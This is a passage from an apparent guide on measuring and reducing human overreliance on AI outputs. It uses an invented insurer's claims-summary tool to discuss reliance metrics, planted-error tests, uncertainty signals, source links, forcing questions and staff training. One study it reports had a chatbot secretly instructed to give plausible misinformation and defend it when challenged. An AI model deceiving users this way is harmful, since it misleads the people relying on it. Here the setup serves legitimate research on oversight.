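Keeping two scores is useful because a change can improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations based on features of the case. But people who saw examples also had lower relative self-reliance than those who saw no explanation.

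A single overall score can hide overreliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An employer who saw only the overall score might mistakenly buy the explanations as a safeguard against AI errors.

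Like the narrower definition of overreliance, the paired measures exclude cases where the person and the AI start with the same answer. This is reasonable for measuring the AI's influence, but it leaves out the ten cases where both were wrong and the claimants received a wrong decision.

One test can also yield several "overreliance rates". The handlers gave up a right answer in 18 of 30 cases, or 60%. They ended with the AI's wrong answer in 28 of 40 cases, or 70%. One formula that Raees and Papangelis list divides the 18 by all 80 initial disagreements, which gives 22.5%. Anyone comparing a supplier's figure with their own should first check which denominator the supplier used.

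Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when a person with AI does better than either the person or the AI alone. The invented handlers were right in 140 cases before seeing the recommendation, the AI in 160 and the two together in 162. The handlers would meet this threshold by two cases, despite giving up 18 right answers. The threshold makes sense for judging whether the combination is worth having, but it is a poor test of whether handlers can resist bad advice.

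Asking for a first answer also changes the job, because handlers in the invented team normally see the summary before the file, if they open the file at all. Having to study the file first will probably make them more careful, so the two-step test's results may be too favourable. The planted-error test is better for estimating how many errors get through in daily work, while the two-step test is better for finding out whether the AI changes people's minds for better or worse.

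### When the answer is a number

Some AI advice is an estimate, such as the cost of a repair, and people can move part of the way towards it. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) gives the standard formula:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If a handler first estimates a roof repair at £4,000, the AI estimates £6,000 and she settles on £5,500, the weight is 1,500 ÷ 2,000, or 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean that she ignored the advice, 0.5 that she averaged the two estimates, and 1 that she fully adopted the AI's. The weight is more informative than the distance between her final estimate and the AI's, because a colleague who started at £5,900 and stayed there would also end up close to the AI's estimate, but with a weight of 0. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*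 (2018) makes this point about apartment prices.

The formula is unreliable when the two estimates start close together. If the colleague instead moved from £5,900 to £6,200, perhaps after rereading the builder's quote, the weight would be 3. If she had started at exactly £6,000, the weight would be undefined because the formula would divide by zero, a problem *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) notes in a study of pathology. An analyst who drops such cases without reporting it will be left with the ones where people and the AI disagreed most.

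The weight of advice also doesn't depend on the true answer. Moving to £5,500 was sensible if the roof ended up costing £5,800, but a mistake if it cost £4,200. The pathology study cites a rule of thumb that a weight of 0.5 is generally rational for well-meant, independent advice. But this rule suits only cases where the person and the tool are about equally accurate.

The tool's record provides a better standard. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, giving the AI's estimate a weight of *w* means treating it as *w* ÷ (1 − *w*) times as precise as one's own. A handler who gives the AI's estimates an average weight of 0.75 therefore treats them as three times as precise as her own. If past repairs show that they are no more precise than hers, she is relying on the AI too much, even if some of her decisions turned out well.

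### Long conversations and partly right text

All these measures assume that an AI system gives a separate piece of advice that is right or wrong, and that the person accepts or rejects it. Conversations with chatbots rarely work like that. A handler might ask about a policy exclusion, question the answer, ask for a draft letter and rewrite half of it. She may have no initial answer of her own to compare with the final one, and the chatbot may have influenced which questions she thought to ask.

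Ibrahim and colleagues describe a user choosing between two options. A chatbot may argue for both, refuse to choose, or recommend one with reasons of varying quality. If the user accepts the chatbot's reasoning but picks the other option, it is unclear whether she relied on the chatbot. Some questions also have no correct answer. Most experiments avoid these difficulties by asking people to judge whether single factual statements are true.

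Ibrahim and colleagues propose different measures for each difficulty.

| Difficulty | Proposed measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Long conversations | How much the person adopts from one turn to the next | Suggestions that shaped the person's thinking without appearing in the text |
| Partly right text | How far the final text differs from the AI's in wording and meaning, and which parts the person accepted | Whether the person checked what she left unchanged |
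| Different standards for different tasks | Whether the person completed the task successfully | Luck and other causes of success or failure |
| No correct answer | Whether people reached their own goals, and how their well-being and behaviour changed | What would have happened without the AI |
| Fluent, persuasive errors | Whether reliance rises and falls with accuracy, and whether people verify, using planted errors | How people behave when nobody is testing them |

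Ibrahim and colleagues propose these measures but do not report experiments showing that they work. Measuring edits is the easiest to automate and probably the easiest to misread, because the size of an edit doesn't show whether it fixed an error. If an AI-written letter wrongly says that storm damage "is not covered", a claims handler can reverse the decision by deleting "not", while a colleague who rewrites every sentence in a friendlier tone may leave the error in place.

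Scoring each fact separately is more useful when the text is partly right. If a summary of a claim contains ten facts and one is wrong, the audit team can record whether the handler corrected that fact, whatever she did with the rest. The planted-error test already allows this if the team scores the error as well as the summary. Otherwise, a handler who rejects a summary for being too long will get credit for catching an error she never noticed.

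Where no correct answer exists, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest judging reliance by its outcome. They would call it overreliance if a person relied on the AI and did not achieve what she wanted. They recommend measuring the outcome immediately for factual questions and days or weeks later for advice. As with Fok and Weld's two loans, bad luck can make sensible reliance look like a mistake. Comparing people with and without the chatbot would help separate the AI's effect from luck, though only for the group as a whole.

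An organisation can track how often staff verify AI outputs without knowing the correct answer for each one. In the earlier example of an invented insurer, an estimated 80 of every 100 errors came from 500 files that staff could identify in advance. If handlers open the original file as often for the other 1,500 claims as for those 500, they are not focusing their checks on the claims most likely to contain errors. File openings are easy to count, but handlers can easily open a file without checking it, so this measure can only supplement a test of whether people catch errors.

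### Signs of overreliance on the screen

Mouse and keyboard activity may also reveal how people work with a chatbot. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded 77 people recruited from two universities as they did three tasks with a chatbot based on GPT-4. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give plausible misinformation and to stand by it when challenged.

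In the first task, participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without. The chatbot's ranking was wrong. In the second, they summarised a 700-word scientific article, and the chatbot's version contained 11 altered facts, such as that sneezing flushes out cells, when the article said particles. In the third, they planned a trip to Copenhagen using suggestions that contained 20 errors, such as false ticket prices. Each trial lasted 15 minutes.

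Liu and colleagues scored the ranking task by how much worse people did with the chatbot than without it, and the other two by the share of errors that remained in the final text. They then divided the recordings into windows of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar sequences of actions. Of 154 groups, 54 passed their reliability checks, and 18 of those had clearly high or low overreliance. The researchers interpreted these as five patterns:

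- **Copying and pasting.** When planning the trip, people with high overreliance copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing. Those with low overreliance did so one to three times and sometimes revised the text.
- **Reading the task first.** In the summary and trip tasks, some people with low overreliance began by reading the instructions or article before using the chatbot. This pattern never appeared in a group with high overreliance.
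- **Going back to the chatbot.** In the ranking task, people with high overreliance returned to the chatbot's answer for each item. Those with low overreliance read it once and then finished the ranking themselves.
- **Rough or precise editing.** When summarising, people with high overreliance scrolled quickly and moved large blocks of text, while those with low overreliance changed particular words and sentences.
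- **Hesitating, then giving in.** Some people in the ranking task paused, questioned the chatbot and then accepted its answer. One wrote that after they discussed the disagreement, "it convinced me".

The last pattern is the most useful warning for employers. These people had doubts, but they put their follow-up questions to the AI system that had made the error, like a claims handler who asks a chatbot "Are you sure?" instead of checking the file. In a log, those questions would look like careful checking.

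The patterns are correlations, and most appeared in only one task. Copying quickly may be a sensible response to a 15-minute limit, and a person who reads first may simply be more interested in the subject. Someone who wrote a short summary could also leave out an error without noticing it and get the same score as someone who had found it. For some patterns, Liu and colleagues give different numbers of participants in their table and their text, so the group sizes are uncertain.

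They say they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance, so an employer should not use these patterns to rate individual staff. Recording every keystroke would also be a serious intrusion for such weak evidence. The patterns are more useful for raising questions, such as why handlers paste whole paragraphs into decision letters. Sometimes the answer will be that the letter template gives them no convenient way to edit.

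### Running a fair test at work

A workplace test has to show how people actually check AI output without harming customers or treating staff unfairly. The safest version uses copies of closed claims in a separate system, where no decision can lead to a payment or a letter. The invented insurer should start with this version, even though handlers will know that no claimant is waiting.

The planted errors should resemble those the tool actually makes. The insurer's auditors found 20 material errors when they compared 400 summaries with their files, so they can plant the same types of error in roughly the same proportions. If most of the real errors were missing facts, a test full of misspelled names would overstate how often handlers catch the tool's errors. An experienced handler who will not take the test should confirm that each planted error is plausible, matters and can be detected from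 the file.

The summaries that are supposed to be correct also need checking, because at the tool's usual error rate of 5%, about eight of the 160 would contain a real error. Handlers in the first test rejected eight of these summaries. Without the check, the insurer might count the detection of real errors as needless rejection.

The proportion of errors affects behaviour as well. One summary in five was wrong in the test, compared with one in twenty in ordinary work, and people who keep finding errors are likely to look harder for the next one. Planting 40 errors among a month's 2,000 live summaries would bring the share only to about 7%, much closer to normal. But a live test is riskier, so it needs strict rules:

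1. The audit team keeps a list of every planted error, with the correct summary beside it.
2. The software blocks payments and letters on those claims until an auditor has restored the correct summary and a handler has decided the claim again.
3. The team excludes urgent claims and any claimant whom a delay could hurt.
4. A second person ticks off every planted error at the end and makes sure that none remains in the file, in the handler's notes or in data that other systems use.

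If the insurer cannot guarantee that it will follow the second rule, it should not plant errors in live work. Developers face a stricter limit with the public, because false medical advice planted in a chatbot's ordinary answers could injure someone. They should instead test people who have agreed to take part, and give them the correct information before they leave.

The number of errors to plant depends on the size of the change the test needs to detect. The invented insurer hopes that extra checking time will raise the catch rate from 40% to 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise that large, it needs about 23 planted errors before the change and 23 after. Detecting a rise to 60% with the same chance takes about 97 each time, and more if results vary between handlers. At the normal error rate, 97 errors would require 1,940 summaries, almost a month's work. A small team may have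 to combine several rounds or accept a rough answer.

Managers should discuss the test with staff and their representatives before it starts. Staff need to know that planted errors will appear during a stated period, what the insurer will record, who will see individual results and how long the insurer will keep them. They do not need to know which summaries contain errors. A secret test might capture more natural behaviour once, but handlers who discovered it would have good reason to distrust their managers, and to doubt later summaries because they suspected planted errors rather than mistakes by the AI.

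No one should be punished for a single result. Suppose all ten handlers are equally careful and each has a 60% chance of missing any planted error. A handler who sees four errors has about a 13% chance of missing them all, and the chance that at least one of the ten does so is about 75%. A manager who disciplined that person would be punishing them for bad luck, since they were as careful as everyone else. Results for the whole team, or for one type of claim, are more reliable and more useful. If everyone misses earlier claims by the same claimant, the insurer should change the summary or the procedure before it blames anyone.

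People are often more alert when they know that someone is testing them. Observation can also disturb their work. When Liu and colleagues asked people in a pilot study to think aloud, some stopped talking and others found the task more demanding. The insurer can reduce the extra alertness by announcing a three-month period for the test instead of a date, but it cannot remove it. It should usually treat the catch rate in a test as a best case, although handlers may take less care with closed claims because their answers have no consequences.

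The insurer can check this using the tool's natural errors. If it keeps both the original summaries and the handlers' corrections, auditors can compare the summaries for a sample of ordinary claims with the claim files and see which errors handlers caught when nobody was testing them. A sample of 400 would contain only about 20 errors, so the comparison would be rough. But if handlers caught 16 of 40 planted errors and only two of 20 natural ones, the insurer should base its risk estimate on the lower rate until it has a larger sample.

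## Designing tools and tasks that prompt checking

Changing an AI tool's interface, or the order in which people work, can reduce the number of wrong outputs they accept. But in experiments, most reductions have been modest, and some popular features have led people to accept more errors. An employer also has to count how often a change makes people reject correct outputs, because a change that makes staff doubt everything replaces overreliance with underreliance.

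### Expressions of uncertainty

People tend to treat an AI answer as certain unless something suggests otherwise. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on plain statements such as "The answer is (A)" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that expressed strong confidence. An opening such as "I'm not sure, but" should therefore give readers a reason to check.

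In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether hedging an AI's answers reduces overreliance. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions and let them search the web. One group worked without AI, and the others saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot, half of them wrong. On the questions Copilot got wrong, people who saw its plain answers were right 33.0% of the time, compared with 64.7% for people without AI. Two other groups, for whom some answers began with a hedge, accepted fewer wrong answers but still did worse than people without AI on the questions Copilot got wrong.

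Other experiments replaced the sentence with colours, percentages or diagrams. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) describes one in which about 400 people solved logic puzzles from a law-school entrance test and estimated quantities. They gave an answer, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o and then answered again. For one group, the advice highlighted words where the model's uncertainty was higher. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), Villavicencio, Pan and Wang gave 192 graduates without medical jobs eight hard medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Some people saw plain answers. Others saw one uncertainty percentage for the whole answer, a diagram with a percentage for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on uncertain words.

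In each pair of figures below, the first is for output without the signal and the second for output with it.

| Signal of uncertainty | Wrong output accepted | Right output rejected |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, but" (Kim and colleagues) | 56% → 48% | 8% → 11% |
| "It's unclear, but" (Kim and colleagues) | 67% → 52% | 5% → 17% |
| Highlighted words, logic puzzles (*To Rely or Not to Rely?*) | 56% → 38% | 34% → 48% |
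| Shaded words, medical questions (Villavicencio and colleagues) | 52% → 57% | 17% → 11% |
| A percentage for each step (Villavicencio and colleagues) | 52% → 52% | 17% → 18% |
| One percentage for the whole answer (Villavicencio and colleagues) | 52% → 55% | 17% → 23% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the logic-puzzle figures include only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. Kim and colleagues' figures come from an exploratory analysis. The numbers in Villavicencio and colleagues' text differ slightly from those in their table, but the pattern is the same.

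People accepted fewer wrong answers when the system expressed uncertainty in a plain sentence, whether "I'm not sure" or "It's unclear". "I'm not sure" led them to reject fewer right answers than "It's unclear", but they were less willing to use a system that used it. The 2024 finding still holds for plain sentences, but more detailed signals have not reliably produced the same benefit. Highlighting helped with the logic puzzles, although people who saw it became more confident when they relied on the advice wrongly than when they relied on it well. With the medical questions, shading significantly increased agreement with the AI overall.

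One reason may be that both tools coloured the words with low probabilities. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word. A low probability can mean only that several words would do equally well, such as "car" and "vehicle", while the model may give a false date the highest probability. A reader who assumes that uncoloured text is correct would miss the false date.

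People who saw the diagram searched the web less than people who saw plain answers, and they clicked on source links for 32% of the questions, compared with 56%. They seem to have studied the diagram instead of the evidence.

The experiments also make hedging look better than it would be with a more accurate tool, because half of the AI's answers were wrong. Suppose the invented insurer's tool put "It's unclear, but" at the start of 1,000 summaries, of which 50 were wrong, and handlers reacted as people did in the experiment. They would accept about eight fewer wrong summaries but needlessly reject about 111 more correct ones. Even if each needless rejection took only the four minutes needed to check the file, the extra rejections would take more than seven hours in total.

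A hedge is therefore useful only if it appears mainly on wrong outputs. In the larger invented team, 100 of 2,000 summaries contain errors and handlers catch 40. Suppose the tool now flags 300 summaries as uncertain. Handlers catch 80% of the errors in flagged summaries, but they relax about the rest and catch only 15% there:

errors caught = 0.8 × errors in flagged summaries + 0.15 × errors in other summaries

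If the flagged summaries contain 60 of the 100 errors, handlers catch 54 errors in total. If they contain only 30, handlers catch about 35, fewer than before the insurer added the flags. The flags help only if the flagged summaries contain at least 39 errors. A random selection of 300 summaries would contain about 15 errors.

Developers can't assume that people will quickly learn to discount an overconfident tool. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, people learned to use the model's expressions of confidence when these matched its accuracy. But when the model was overconfident, they relied on 81% of its confident answers in the first 20 rounds, although only 66% were right. Their performance still suffered after several rounds in which the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

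People also interpret confidence labels differently. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer and she wouldn't need to, so a label intended to guide checking would give her a reason to skip it.

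In a later experiment, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer. One wrong answer recommended watering a snake plant every day. People rated the accuracy of answers with a high-confidence label at 3.77 on a five-point scale, and those with a low-confidence label at 3.62. The experiment did not measure whether anyone acted on the answers, but such a small difference seems unlikely to change many decisions.

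### Explanations and source links

Explanations are supposed to help people judge an AI's reasoning and reject its answer if the reasoning is bad. But in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, explanations mainly helped people accept good advice from the older type of AI model.

A language model that gives a wrong answer can also write a fluent explanation for it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on the AI's answers, including wrong ones. People who rely more on the AI should also reject fewer right answers, so whether explanations help overall depends partly on how often the AI is wrong.

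Longer explanations may make overreliance worse. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations increased confidence in AI answers but did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. If an insurer had its AI tool add a paragraph of reasoning to every summary, its claims handlers might become more confident without catching more errors.

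Explanations can help users notice wrong answers. In the 2025 experiments, users relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. For example, a handler might notice that a summary says the policy covers flooding but later cites a flood exclusion. A false explanation that was consistent throughout would give no such warning. Ibrahim and colleagues also describe explanations that adapt to the model's confidence, for example by presenting alternatives when confidence is low. Like other uncertainty signals, these would be less useful if the model was confidently wrong.

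The evidence for source links is stronger. In the 2025 experiments, clickable sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. Unlike an explanation, a link can take the reader to evidence that the model did not write.

But people have to open the link and read the source. Participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues clicked on links for about a third of the questions, yet reported using the linked sources for roughly two-thirds. One participant assumed that an answer was right if the link's title agreed with it. Surveys are likely to miss this difference. In a survey of 1,000 AI users by Warren and colleagues, 94.7% said they checked chatbot answers some but not all of the time, and another 1.4% said they always did.

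A link can also make a wrong answer look better supported than it is. The model may have misrepresented or invented the source. Microsoft tells product teams to consider novices in particular, who may not know enough to spot a mistake even with the evidence in front of them. For example, a new claims handler could open the right page of a policy and still misread the exclusion.

The best links take the reader straight to the passage that supports a statement. In the hypothetical claims team, a link from "date of loss: 14 March" to the right line of the claim form would let staff check the date in seconds, while a link to a 90-page file would save them little time.

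Links don't help handlers notice a fact that the summary leaves out, because there is no sentence to attach them to. To address this, the insurer could give every summary the same headings, including one for earlier claims. If the tool found none, it would have to write "none found" and link to the claimant's history, so the handler could check with one click. The tool could still write "none found" wrongly, and handlers might learn to skip the heading, so the insurer would need to test whether the new layout raised the catch rate.

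### Questions and delays before accepting

Cognitive forcing means adding a step, such as a question or a delay, that makes a person think before accepting an output. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists interrupt hasty decisions. Buçinca and co-authors published the best-known test with AI advice in 2021. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance in that test compared with ordinary explanations, but that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

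It is unclear whether the benefit extends to longer text from language models. Ghosh and colleagues asked 214 people to review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks. They planted an error in three of the plans, such as a missing step in a plan for tidying council minutes, and the drafts for those three tasks repeated the errors. Before giving a final judgement, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to consider what would happen if the most important step failed. A third did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

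Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively, but it significantly outperformed only the what-if question. No group differed significantly from the "Proceed" group in how often it accepted faulty drafts or rejected good ones.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, found that the assumptions question reduced the odds of a correct judgement compared with no question. That analysis may have swapped correct and incorrect judgements, because it exactly reverses the order of the four groups and makes the faulty drafts look easier to judge than the good ones. If so, its results would support the assumptions question. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the experiment is a poor basis for choosing a design.

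Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, but the group that answered it accepted more faulty drafts than any other group. An employer that chose between the two designs by asking staff which they preferred might therefore choose the worse one.

Leaving out the AI's final answer is another way to make people think. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, one group received the model's reasoning but had to work out the answer it supported. In the logic puzzles, this group followed 37% of unhelpful advice, compared with 56% in the group that received ordinary advice. It also ignored 42% of helpful advice, compared with 34% in the other group, but that difference could be due to chance.

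The drawback was clearer when people estimated quantities and had to do the last calculation themselves. If any movement towards the AI's estimate counts as reliance, the share of unhelpful advice they followed fell from 85% to 57%, but the share of helpful advice they ignored rose from 9% to 33%. They also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as the ordinary group, relative to the time they took over their own first estimate. Some probably decided that the calculation was not worth the effort and kept their first estimate.

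A forcing question should therefore take little effort and be hard to answer without checking. In the hypothetical claims team, a handler can answer "Have you checked the file?" with a click, but has to look in the claims history to answer "What was the date of the last claim?", unless the summary gives the date. If the question took 30 seconds, asking it for all 2,000 summaries would cost about £500 a month at £30 an hour, or £125 if it were asked only for the 500 files most likely to contain errors. The insurer should also change the question occasionally, or handlers may stop looking at anything else.

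### The person's own judgement first

People who make their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation can compare the two. If the two differ, they have a reason to look again, which someone who sees only the AI's recommendation may not have.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* points out that answering before seeing the advice can itself count as cognitive forcing. Everyone in that experiment answered first, so the results cannot show how much difference it made, but they do show that it is not enough. People who received ordinary advice still followed it in 56% of the logic puzzles where it was unhelpful and differed from their first answer. They also ignored 34% of the helpful advice.

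Answering first could also make people defend a wrong decision. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes a 249-person study by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju in which people who overestimated their ability tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted. The study did not test the effect of answering first, but overconfident people might be especially reluctant to abandon a decision they had written down.

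The main drawback of this method is the time it takes. An AI summary saves a handler almost no time if she has to read the whole file first. The method makes more sense for the 40 very large claims that the hypothetical insurer already has someone read in full each month. Writing down a decision and a reason might add a minute to each claim, at a total cost of £20 a month.

The software must hide the AI's recommendation until the handler has recorded her decision. Otherwise she may read the recommendation first and write a reason to match. A handler in a hurry could also type "pay" just to see the recommendation, so the form should ask for a fact from the file that supports the decision. The recorded decisions would also let the insurer calculate how often the AI's advice changes right decisions into wrong ones.

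### AI-written critiques

A tool can also have an AI model criticise an output before a person accepts it. The critique might point out that a summary does not mention the surveyor's report, so the handler would know what to look for. Microsoft lists AI critiques among features that might make errors easier to spot, but gives no test results for them. The nearest evidence from Ghosh and colleagues is inconclusive, since GPT-4o wrote the multiple-choice questions about assumptions in their experiment.

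The critic needs access to the original file. If it reads only the summary, it can find contradictions but cannot detect that the summary omits an earlier claim. Even with the file, it may share the first model's weaknesses, especially if the same model does both jobs.

A critic that raises many false alarms can also increase wrong rejections. Suppose the invented insurer's critic flags 70 of the 100 faulty summaries and 10% of the 1,900 correct ones. Of its 260 warnings, 190 will be false. Handlers who find that nearly three in four warnings are false may start to ignore them all. The 30 faulty summaries that the critic missed would be more dangerous than before if handlers treated the absence of a warning as approval.

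An insurer can test this by showing some handlers the summary with the critique and others the summary alone, with the same errors planted in both. It should report the catch rate separately for errors the critic missed. Only people can catch those errors, and a rise in the overall rate could hide a fall in how often they do.

### General disclaimers

A fixed notice that AI can make mistakes is the cheapest control. It did surprisingly well in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, given that it does not identify which output is wrong. One group's advice ended with a reminder to verify the information and adapt it to the problem. In the logic puzzles, this group followed 44% of unhelpful advice, compared with 56% for people without the reminder, and ignored 29% of helpful advice, compared with 34%.

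Neither change was clearly significant by itself, but the reminder was the only design that significantly improved a measure combining the two. It also added little time. But when the same people estimated quantities, the combined measure did not improve significantly.

Each person solved only two logic puzzles, so the experiment cannot show whether anyone would still notice the reminder after seeing it 500 times. People learn to ignore warnings that are usually unnecessary. Major chatbots already carry such notices, as Villavicencio and colleagues point out, and users still often accept wrong answers. Some may see a warning as legal protection for the company. One participant in the study by Kim and colleagues thought the AI expressed uncertainty to avoid responsibility.

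An employer can reasonably keep a disclaimer because it costs almost nothing, but should not count it as an effective control without measuring its effect. The effect of a notice would probably last longer if it appeared only where the tool often fails. The hypothetical insurer could display "summaries of files like this often miss earlier claims" on long files.

### Choosing controls for a task

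A design that works for one task can fail for another, even with the same people, so an organisation should test it on its own work before introducing it everywhere. For example, an insurer could give half its handlers a new screen and the other half the old one, and plant the same errors in the AI output both groups see. It could then compare how often each group accepts wrong output, how often it rejects correct output, and how long it takes.

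A deploying organisation can usually change the order of work, the forms staff use and the instructions it gives the model. For instance, it could instruct a chatbot to say when it is unsure, but this would not make the model better at detecting its errors. Only the supplier is likely to have the data to show whether the tool tends to express uncertainty in the answers it gets wrong.

Warren and colleagues cite research in which highlighting the parts of the code that programmers were likely to edit helped them finish faster. Likely edits are a more useful signal than the probability of each word, but finishing faster does not necessarily mean that programmers accepted fewer errors. A programmer can also judge first by writing tests from the specification before seeing the AI's code, but those tests would catch only the failures the programmer had thought of.

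The experiments give some support for using links and plain hedges. The fixed headings for documents and the tests for code are proposals based on how errors arise, so they need a trial before organisations adopt them.

| Task | Control to try first | What the organisation can change itself | What it must ask of the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick factual lookup | A link to the supporting passage, and a plain hedge when the tool can't confirm the answer | Which trusted sources the tool searches, where its settings allow this | Error rates for hedged and unhedged answers; links that open at the right passage |
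| Long document | Fixed headings, each with a link, including "none found" | The summary template and the questions handlers must answer from the file | Links to exact pages; error rates that include omissions |
| Consequential decision about a person | A written judgement before the AI's recommendation appears | The order of work, the decision form and the time allowed | A way to hide the recommendation; a record of first and final decisions |
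| Software code | Tests written before the programmer sees the code, then highlights on parts likely to need editing | When programmers write tests, and which tests the code must pass | How the tool chooses what to highlight; evidence that programmers miss fewer errors with it |

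## Training staff and keeping their skills

Training seems to help most when people experience a tool's mistakes. General lessons about AI and instructions to be sceptical of it have had weak or mixed effects on how often people accept wrong output. Staff also need enough skill to recognise an error, and some may lose that skill, or never learn it, if AI does most of their work.

### What to teach

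A claims handler needs to know what errors the summary tool makes on her kind of claim, how to check for them, when not to use the tool and whom to tell about a mistake. The invented insurer could cover all of this in 90 minutes, using closed claims as examples:

- Summaries of long files, and of files from repeat claimants, often leave out earlier claims.
- To find a missing claim, the handler has to open the claims history.
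- Nobody should use a chatbot to translate repair invoices or to judge whether a claimant is lying.
- Handlers should report errors to a named person on the audit team, who warns the others and adds the error to the next session.

A general AI-awareness course typically explains how language models work and warns that they make things up. It may help the insurer meet its legal duty on AI literacy, but it leads handlers to look for invented facts, when this tool's most common fault is omitting real ones.

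Staff learn even less from terms of use. Some tools require users to agree to statements such as "I will check my outputs before using them". Government Communications notes that few people read such notices, and compares them to "may contain nuts" labels, which people with allergies often miss.

An organisation also has to choose which errors to teach, since nobody will remember 40 of them. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures for this:

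coverage = errors that fit the pattern ÷ all errors

error ratio = wrong outputs that fit the pattern ÷ right outputs that fit the pattern

In the invented claims team, 80 of every 100 errors are in 500 files that staff can identify in advance. This pattern has a coverage of 80% and an error ratio of 0.19 (80 wrong summaries ÷ 420 right ones). Stringham and colleagues treated a pattern as worth teaching if its ratio was at least 0.5, which means that at least one answer in three is wrong. The insurer's ratio is well below that, though the researchers accept that a lower ratio may matter in serious decisions such as medical diagnosis. In their guidelines, they also tell people not to use the AI at all for certain questions. If the insurer applied that rule to these files, handlers would lose 420 right summaries to avoid 80 wrong ones, so it should instead tell them to open the file.

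Better models may have fewer error patterns that staff can be taught to spot. In Stringham and colleagues' study of school maths problems, five problem types met the threshold for GPT-3.5 and accounted for 37.6% of its errors. Only one type did for the stronger GPT-4o, and it accounted for 11.2%, so a lesson about that type would have left out almost nine in ten of the model's errors. The insurer would also have to repeat its analysis whenever the developer changed the model, or handlers might keep looking for the old model's mistakes.

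Teaching people these patterns helped them predict when a model would be wrong, but it did not make the people and the model more accurate as a team. Stringham and colleagues point out that someone may rightly doubt an answer and still be unable to work out the correct one. A handler who knows that an earlier claim may be missing also has to know how to search for it.

### Evidence that training changes behaviour

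Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short training text on final-year school students. A randomly chosen group read an explanation of how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. All the students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations, and the text did not significantly reduce overreliance. According to the University of Warwick's summary of the paper, the text also made students ignore more of the correct recommendations.

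Warnings have had mixed results. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes three experiments in which people classified cases with advice from a biased AI model. In one, participants learned how often the model was wrong, and in another they read a general warning that it could make mistakes. Both groups followed wrong advice less often than people who received no warning. In the remaining experiment, a general warning did not stop people from following wrong advice while they worked with the AI, although they were less likely to repeat its errors when they decided alone.

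Urging people to distrust AI may even do harm. Peters and Scharlau urged scepticism on people who were classifying images with AI advice that got worse during the experiment. This did not improve performance and tended to worsen it, according to TRR 318, the German research programme behind the study. Knowing more about AI does not guarantee good judgement either. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a study in which ChatGPT users with more AI literacy overestimated their own performance by more than novices did.

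An experiment that Manzey worked on found that training had a large benefit, though only for one kind of error. His review with Parasuraman of the evidence on older kinds of automation, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions", which is too pessimistic if it means that training never helps.

In that experiment, reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had engineering students run a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also failed to report two of the ten faults during practice.

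The students then worked for 100 minutes. The aid handled nine faults correctly and failed to report the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% did not notice that fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed faults during practice. When the aid missed another fault later, the figures were 22% and 18%. Experiencing one real failure seems to have made the first group about as alert as the second.

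But practice with missed alarms did not protect the students from wrong advice. When the aid gave a false diagnosis at the end of the session, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that used false diagnoses in training instead. Those participants checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not become more watchful when the aid reported no problem. The invented insurer should use examples of both missing claims and wrong dates, because practice with one may not help handlers find the other.

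A fifth of the students who followed the false diagnosis had looked at all the information they needed to reject it. Telling these students to check more would not have helped, because they had already checked and still missed the aid's error. The experiment also can't show how large the benefit would be in an office or how long it would last, because the analysis covered only 23 students, who were tested on the same day as their training.

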